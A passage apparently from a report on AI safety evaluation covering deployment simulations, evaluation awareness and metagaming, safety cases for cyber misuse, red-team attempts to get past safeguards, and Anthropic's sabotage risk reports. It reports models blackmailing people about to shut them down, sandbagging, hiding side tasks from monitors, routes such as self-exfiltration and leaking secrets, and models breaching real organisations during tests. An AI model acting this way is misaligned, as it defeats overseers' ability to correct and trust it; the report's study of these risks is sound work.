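The error from the conversations may be harder to remove, because the way people use ChatGPT keeps changing. A single model's rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

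### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked will behave better in tests than in use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen.

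| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included a mathematics competition and coding tasks, which the separate copy recognised largely from their format. Such recognition matters little if the model is trying its best anyway, but it matters much more in alignment tests. A monitoring model rated how strongly metagaming influenced the model's decisions on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 51 in tests for scheming and 73 in tests for reward hacking, compared with less than 0.1 in both the simulation and real use.

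Misbehavior rates are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors make models suspect they are being tested.

The comparison leaves out one possible clue. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, the new model continues from an older model's replies, and a capable model might detect the difference.

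Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down what it is considering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed an earlier model, o3, through training. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 55% of attempts late in one stage of training to 3% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. They could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

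### How rare a behaviour the simulation can detect

By the 3/n limit derived earlier, if an event happens once in every 1,000 replies, a tester needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers usually need to see more than one case. When Williams and colleagues searched real GPT-5.4 conversations for new behaviours, they assumed that the search would reliably find a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each behaviour therefore needs a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, so the sample must be large enough to contain about 20 cases of it on average. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 cases.

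| True rate | Replies needed to see it once | To find it as a new behaviour | To measure it within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 35,000 | 105,000 | 700,000 | 3.4 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 4 million | 19 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 200 million | 960 million |

The search covered 700,000 conversations and found no new behaviours, but a search of that size could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI says the lowest rate it can measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

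That floor still allows many cases at ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025. If each sent only ten messages a week, a behaviour at the floor would occur 25,000 times a week, and one that occurred once in 10 million messages would occur 500 times. Such numbers are tolerable for calculator hacking but would not be for detailed help with a suicide, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing and other targeted work for severe harms.

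### Estimating rarer outputs

Testers can sample more heavily where they expect misbehavior and then correct for the oversampling, which avoids generating hundreds of millions of replies. Williams and colleagues propose this as a next step and cite several recent works as groundwork, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) and *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026).

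Suppose 1% of messages concern medication, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100,000 of those and a safe answer to all other messages. The overall rate of dangerous answers is then 1 in 10 million, so a tester who samples at random needs about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who samples only messages about medication needs about 300,000, and can multiply the rate they find by 1% to get the overall rate.

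Targeted sampling can measure a rare harm with fewer replies only if somebody has thought of which messages are likely to cause it. If the model also gave dangerous answers to 1 in a million of the other messages, the true overall rate would be about 11 times the estimate, and the tester would not notice. To show that the other 99% of messages add less than 1 in 10 million to the overall rate, the tester would again need to check about 30 million replies to them and find no dangerous answers.

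With a language model, unlike a car, a tester can calculate the chance of a particular output without waiting for it to appear. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the chance of that exact reply, even if it is one in a billion. But a model can word the same dangerous advice in countless ways, and a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them to find the chance of that advice.

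### Missing conversations, mistaken graders and simulated tools

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. They exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, programs that other companies build on the models, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they want to keep private, so the rates there could be quite different. The real rates exclude the same conversations, so even a perfect match would not show how often ChatGPT misbehaves in them.

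The same grader, a version of GPT-5, is also used for both the forecast and the rate measured in real use. If it misses half of all cases in both, the two figures can still agree, though each will be half the true rate. False alarms matter even more for rare behaviours. In GPT-5.4's real use, the grader flagged 5.2 replies per 100,000 for reinforcing delusional or similar beliefs. If it wrongly flagged just 1 harmless reply in 20,000, false alarms could account for nearly all of these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports such mistakes in another safety test, where a worse score came from requests to translate disallowed text, which OpenAI's rules permit.

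For several kinds of deception, the grader also needs to read the model's reasoning, which may become harder. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each simulation covers a single reply. Early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but some harms build up over a conversation. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence at three times the forecast rate, possibly because the old model had written everything before the final reply in the simulations.

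Testing a model that uses tools is harder still, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A language model acting as judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them; guessing would give 50%.

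This supports forecasts for models that work much like their predecessors. The long-running model in the previous section differs because earlier models' conversations would contain few of the situations in which it misbehaved. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

### Checking the forecasts from outside

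OpenAI built the models, the graders and the simulation, and only OpenAI holds the real conversations. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the researchers did not look at the real rates early, whereas in the IDx-DR trial a contractor held the results.

Williams and colleagues disclose two mistakes, found after they saw the results, that had favoured their method. One had weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. With both corrected, the simulation's forecasts of actual rates still beat those from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation. The advantage was not significant with the forecasts they registered before the release (p = 0.13). OpenAI's announcement is less complete, because it compares the simulation with the previous release's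 rates only for behaviours that changed a lot.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outside testers also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

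An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which no company's private data allows. But if misbehavior occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of this size would contain only about five cases. To check its forecasts, the auditor would also need each company to publish its actual rates after release.

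## The argument that a model is too weak to cause harm

Deployment simulation would probably miss a harm that occurs in one reply in ten million, such as real help with a serious cyberattack. For harms like this, AI developers have mostly relied on an inability argument, the claim that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

Earlier papers had only sketched such arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out in full for cyberattacks, using Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The model in the template is hypothetical, so it has no real scores.

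### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

| Step | Claim | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about known and novel kinds of attack |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | Expert review of which attackers, methods and targets matter |
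| Proxy tasks | The model performs below the apprentice's level on two sets of exercises, one for finding security flaws and one for exploiting them | Evidence that the exercises predict real attacks, and scores from real people for comparison |
| Evaluation | The model scored below that level in every test set-up | The results, an independent check, and evidence that testers drew out the model's full ability |

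Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk.

A developer cannot test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so it promises to watch for novel attacks, to revise the safety case if one appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues leave two defeaters unanswered: the harm may come faster than the response, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies.

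For known attacks, the developer combines a type of attacker, a method and a target into a risk model. The technical non-expert in the example could be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. If the analyst can work as effectively as the apprentice by using the AI model, this counts as "uplift", and the claim is false.

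The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

### Three weak joints

The list of risk models may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues distinguish seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state, and each tier could use many methods against many targets. To avoid testing every combination, the developer tests the easiest ones and infers that a model that fails those will fail the harder ones too. This inference assumes that models and people find the same things hard, but the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

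The template also measures only whether a model makes attackers more skilled. If a criminal used the model to attack a hundred times as many companies without becoming more skilled, the template would not count this as uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave attacks by a model acting on its own for later work.

The second link in the argument is between the exercises and real attacks. Most exercises test one skill at a time, while an attacker has to chain many steps together. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row only 19% of the time if it had one try at each, so scores on single steps can overstate the danger. They can also understate it, because a model that can retry or work around a failed step may succeed more often than its scores suggest.

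Only the second kind of error is dangerous for an inability argument, so a developer can use tests that are easier than reality. If a model can't break into an undefended practice network, it is unlikely to break into a defended one. But if it succeeds, the developer learns little about how it would do against real defences.

The comparison with people is also uncertain, because volunteers in a study may try less hard than real attackers, so the developer may misjudge what an apprentice can do. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could lead a developer to choose tasks its model does badly on.

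Finally, the argument depends on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a test because testers gave it poor instructions, no tools or too little time. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and extra training until the gains level off. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In 2024, they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. That is harder to assume now that researchers have seen models reason about how testers will grade them.

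Even with perfect elicitation, a few failed runs are weak evidence of inability. Suppose a model would succeed in one attempt out of ten. It has a 35% chance of failing ten test runs in a row, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. From ten straight failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 26%.

These doubts add up because the conclusion depends on every claim being true. If the argument rests on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later work could assign probabilities to the claims.

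### How the premise expired

AISI built a more realistic test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to do so. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

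AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Capture-the-flag scores also rose. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Under the template, the developer must show that its model performs below an apprentice, who ranks three attacker tiers below a state and two skill levels below an expert.

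A model's measured ability also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI found that each tenfold increase in a model's computing budget improved its performance in the simulated attacks by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest budget, 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI caps its shorter exercises at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and warns that the capped results understate what models can do. A developer who used them in an inability argument would be relying on poor elicitation.

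In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a developer's model could handle tasks a quarter as long as its danger threshold allowed, its successors would reach the threshold in about nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an inability argument included a margin for a year of better tools and prompts, plus some further training, after which the developer would have to write a new safety case. But this margin only covers improvements to one model, and a new model needs its own argument from the start.

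The completed runs do not prove that these models could defeat a well-run company's defences, because the simulated networks have no active defenders, the attacker starts with access to the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has been given access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

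On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result helps estimate the damage Astra could do, but it is not enough for an inability argument, which requires the model to be unable to cause harm even in the easiest risk models.

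When a model has a dangerous capability, developers need another argument for its safety. They can still argue that a weaker model is unable to cause the same harm, or that the model is unable to cause a different one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly separates a safety case based on the model's limits from one based on the measures that stop people from misusing it.

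### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer whose model can help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and banning suspicious accounts.

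The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need, and the red team tries to get useful answers to them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. When a tester would have been banned, the developer lets them continue but adds the time needed to get a new account to their total, which it estimates from a separate test.

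The next step is to ask how many attackers would put in that much effort. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

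The red team's results determine p(t) for the safeguarded model. If a novice would need one month with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes two more, the novice has the same chance of success after three months with the safeguarded model as after one month with the unprotected model.

In an invented example, 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause $10 million of damage, and the safeguards triple the time they need.

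| Time the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.5% | 15% | 2% |
| Expected damage per year | | $0.5 million | $18.6 million | $2.3 million |

The model would add $18.1 million of expected damage per year without safeguards and $1.8 million with them. If the threshold is $2 million, the developer can release the safeguarded model.

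Nearly all the remaining damage comes from the ten novices who are willing to spend a year. If there were 20 of them, the added damage would be $3.3 million and the developer could not release the model. The red team can't determine how many there are, because that depends on how persistent real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate the number, and call the whole calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

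The shape of the testers' curve matters as much as their average effort. Suppose they spend two months finding a trick that works on every request, and after that the safeguards no longer slow them down. A novice with a year would then get ten months of useful work from the model instead of four. A six-week test would end too early to detect this.

Someone may also publish such a trick after release. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is heading for the threshold. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden total failure of the safeguards with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

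### What the safeguards argument still assumes

An argument that relies on safeguards shares some weaknesses of the inability argument. The set of requests has to represent real attacks, just as the proxy tasks did. The red team has to be at least as capable as the novices, so Clymer and colleagues specify skilled testers who earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and have no shares in the company.

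The argument also contains a smaller inability claim. The argument requires the model to behave in the test as it would in use, and part of the evidence for this is that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Developers will have to recheck this claim as models improve, as they had to recheck the claim about cyberattacks.

The calculation suits slow attacks by novices. It assumes that anyone who succeeds has spent at least two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. This seriously limits its use for cyberattacks now that a model can complete a simulated one by itself. If a model carries out most of an attack, the attacker may finish well before the developer's month is over. The argument also assumes that the model adds no significant risk by helping anyone other than novices,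 which would be hard to claim for a model at OpenAI's Critical level.

### Whether AI researchers have borrowed only the form

Buhl and colleagues give general reasons to use safety cases for frontier models. A developer who has to write out its argument may notice gaps in it, and others can see which claims fail when the evidence changes. Safety cases are also more flexible than fixed rules. If regulators had required every developer to run a particular set of cyber exercises in 2024, the best models might now pass them all, and the results would no longer distinguish between them. AISI started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff helped write both examples in this section.

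Buhl and colleagues also list drawbacks of safety cases. Reviewing one takes judgement, so a bad one may sometimes pass, and a regulator that lets companies choose their own methods may come to depend on those companies for expertise. They think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for the highest-risk models, partly because only a few companies build them and those companies can afford the work.

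Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI too, but object to how AI researchers write them. Researchers justify the method by its history in aviation and nuclear power, so the justification fails if they leave out the practices those industries rely on. Most of the researchers' safety cases, for example, start only when the model is finished. Feakins and colleagues also point out that none of the work they surveyed had gone through formal peer review.

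One of their examples is the claim, in the template by Goemans and colleagues, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. The template's evidence for this claim is that the developer will watch for such attacks and respond, but no argument connects the two. This gap matters because the argument would have to explain why the response will be fast enough, and Goemans and colleagues raised doubts about that without resolving them.

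Frontier safety cases usually cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also question whether a fault such as a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. Developers who ignore the fault until then lose the warning that smaller incidents could have given them.

Their own worked case, in Goal Structuring Notation, starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events. The model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument for each event has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after release.

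For weapons, Feakins and colleagues trace the capability to information in the training data. The developer can't remove all of that information, so it trains the model to refuse, then trains it further to catch requests that still get through. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This provides a record of what the developer did to reduce the danger before it had a finished model to test, which the other two examples mostly lack. The approach would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because defenders need the same knowledge to find flaws in their own systems.

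However, their case concerns no particular model and relies on published research on methods such as data filtering and monitoring. It includes no test result that could make the top claim fail. By contrast, Goemans and colleagues compare a score with a baseline, and Clymer and colleagues compare a risk with a threshold. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British rule that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this rule, the risk owner can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. It is unclear how this would work for a danger they describe as seemingly infinite in severity, since almost no cost would be out of proportion to it.

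Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Dillon Bowen and three co-authors worry that a developer could stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads the method, because military engineers keep re-evaluating a system until it goes out of service. They are right about good practice, but the Nimrod shows that an organisation can have a rule requiring re-evaluation and not follow it.

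The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think he is really criticising badly made safety cases, since a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development. But the problem he describes resembles the confirmation bias in the Nimrod case, and a better method would not remove a company's interest in a favourable conclusion. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports, which describe the danger without having to conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic now publishes reports under that name.

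## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside review

Anthropic published its first risk report, a pilot covering its model Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by the pilot's lead author (Bowman, 2025), describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The pilot covers the harm a real model might do on its own initiative, whereas the examples in the previous section were about people misusing a hypothetical model.

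### The harm and nine routes to it

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses sabotage risk, meaning the risk that Opus 4's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people cause deliberately with the model's help, and milder faults such as sycophancy. The report covers nine events that could help lead to a catastrophe, most of which would happen inside Anthropic, where the model gets powerful tools earliest.

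| What Opus 4 might do | Actions needed | Protection from its lack of dangerous goals | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety research slightly badly, again and again | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Plant security holes for later models to use | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupt later models' training data | Some, fairly difficult | Strong | Moderate |
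| Leak Anthropic's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copy itself out of the company | Few, difficult | Moderate | Strong |
| Run unauthorised copies inside the company | Some, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distort decisions in a major government | Many, fairly difficult | Strong | Moderate |

The grades are Anthropic's judgements. On eight of the nine routes, Anthropic grades the model's lack of dangerous goals at least as highly as monitoring, so most of the argument depends on the model lacking such goals.

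Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, because a leak takes no skill and a few could do great damage. In a small test, Opus 4 came across documents that exposed serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and leaked nothing in 110 runs. The 3/n limit puts its leak rate in such situations below 2.7% if the runs are independent. But the testers used only 11 scenarios and ran each ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the limit rises to about 24%.

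### Three claims about the model

Anthropic supports its assessment of most routes with three general claims.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Evidence from tests | Evidence from use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Scores on long programming and other tasks | Obvious mistakes, such as errors in simple arithmetic | It is very unlikely to be faking this weakness |
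| It can't reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks | Three tests of covert sabotage | Staff have seen no complex misbehaviour that left no clear traces | Attempts would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between conversations | An audit using more than a dozen methods | Monitoring of staff's use; earlier models behaved after release much as they had in tests | Its bad behaviour in extreme scenarios comes from those scenarios |

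In one of the sabotage tests, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it kept mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that better prompts might have improved its performance, so this inability argument has the usual weakness that the test may not have elicited the model's full ability.

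The audit did find that, in extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down. The model nearly always did so openly, and Anthropic infers that if there had been many subtler attempts, it would have noticed at least some of them.

These claims depend on one another. Auditors can trust what they see only if the model can't hide its goals, and much of the evidence that it can't hide them comes from its written reasoning. If a model can conceal a motive without reasoning about it in writing, the second and third claims are both weaker.

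Anthropic concluded that sabotage risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the risk pathways well enough to agree on one. It based the conclusion on four things: the model's limited abilities, its lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It warned that substantially weakening any of these could substantially increase the risk.

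### What METR accepted, disputed and could not check

Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall conclusion and with the assessment of all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding and about goals. METR thought training could teach a model to leave its motives out of its written reasoning, and that the model might recognise tests without mentioning it. This would make the audit less reliable than Anthropic claimed, but METR considered it unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

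The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake that an outsider with only the published argument could not have discovered. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn not to mention them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

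METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training since earlier models, and the claim of similarity is based partly on those estimates. METR also wanted to interview employees to check the company's written answers, which remain confidential, but had completed only one interview when it published. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

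METR asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents. Both requests became more important in 2026.

### From a pilot to regular reports

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so relied more on subjective judgement than the company liked.

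Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again rates the risk as very low but not negligible. The model's unreliability on complex tasks, previously a main claim, is now one of the reasons for believing that the model could not undermine the audit of its goals. The argument therefore depends even more on that audit. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and METR (2026) notes that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the audit.

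Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version, 3.0, dropped that unilateral commitment. It requires Risk Reports, which cover several kinds of catastrophe across Anthropic's models. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months.

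METR was more critical of part of the first Risk Report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of such staff could disagree. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but Anthropic would still be relying on its employees' opinions instead of a measurement.

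In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes this rating and Anthropic's statement that the model's abilities in autonomous research and engineering "far exceed" those of earlier ones. This increase in ability weakened two of the four grounds for the pilot's conclusion, namely limited abilities and similarity to earlier models.

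### Breaches during misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar gives details from Anthropic's account. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One model, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

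The breaches are consistent with the claim that the models lack persistent dangerous goals, because the pilot had allowed for clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. The breaches count more heavily against the premise that Anthropic would notice such actions and respond in time. For example, suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the company's checks are poor, and expects a breach to go unnoticed for three months 80% of the time if they are poor and 10% of the time if they are good. After one such breach, the chance that the checks are poor rises to 47%.

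Mythos 5's failure was also the reverse of the one Anthropic and METR had discussed, in which a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 carried out a real attack because it mistook reality for a test. Auditing a model's goals may not reveal this problem, since a model with harmless goals can still make this mistake.

Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to a list of criticisms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfiguration can explain how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 dismissed its own correct reasoning.

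Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This counts in the report's favour, because the company changed its conclusion within weeks of learning about the breaches.

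The same report revealed another problem that had gone unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company went eleven months without these filters on its contractors' exchanges. The filters protect against a different danger, but the lapse resembles the error in the Nimrod's safety case, which described a fire-suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

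### What the change from "very low" to "low" means

A reader can't tell how much the risk rose from a change in rating from "very low" to "low". If "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and "low" meant 1 in 100, the risk rose a hundredfold, but if they meant 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, it only doubled. METR's review of the pilot uses the words loosely, calling the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text.

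Anthropic had a fair reason for giving no number in the pilot, since a precise figure would have implied knowledge that nobody had. But it could have given a range. The "occasional" rating in Khlaaf's example is also a word, but it has a defined range of probabilities. On its policy page, Anthropic says that Risk Reports "quantify risk".

Axios reports that the higher rating did not lead Anthropic to slow development broadly, although the company had no plan to release its strongest model, known as Model 2. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but it does not require the company to act on a worse rating.

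A rating would commit Anthropic to more if the company stated in advance what would change the rating. It could promise to raise the rating and suspend similar tests if a model's unauthorised action on an outside system went unnoticed for more than a week. The April breach would have met this condition, but nobody found it until July, so the promise would have had no effect before then. Anthropic would therefore also have to test its checks by planting fake breaches in its records. If staff and monitors caught all of 60 varied examples, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of breaches like the planted ones.

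The rating should rise further if there is evidence directly against the claim about goals, such as a model hiding a breach from its overseers or pursuing the same unauthorised aim in many unconnected conversations.

### Reviewers get more access

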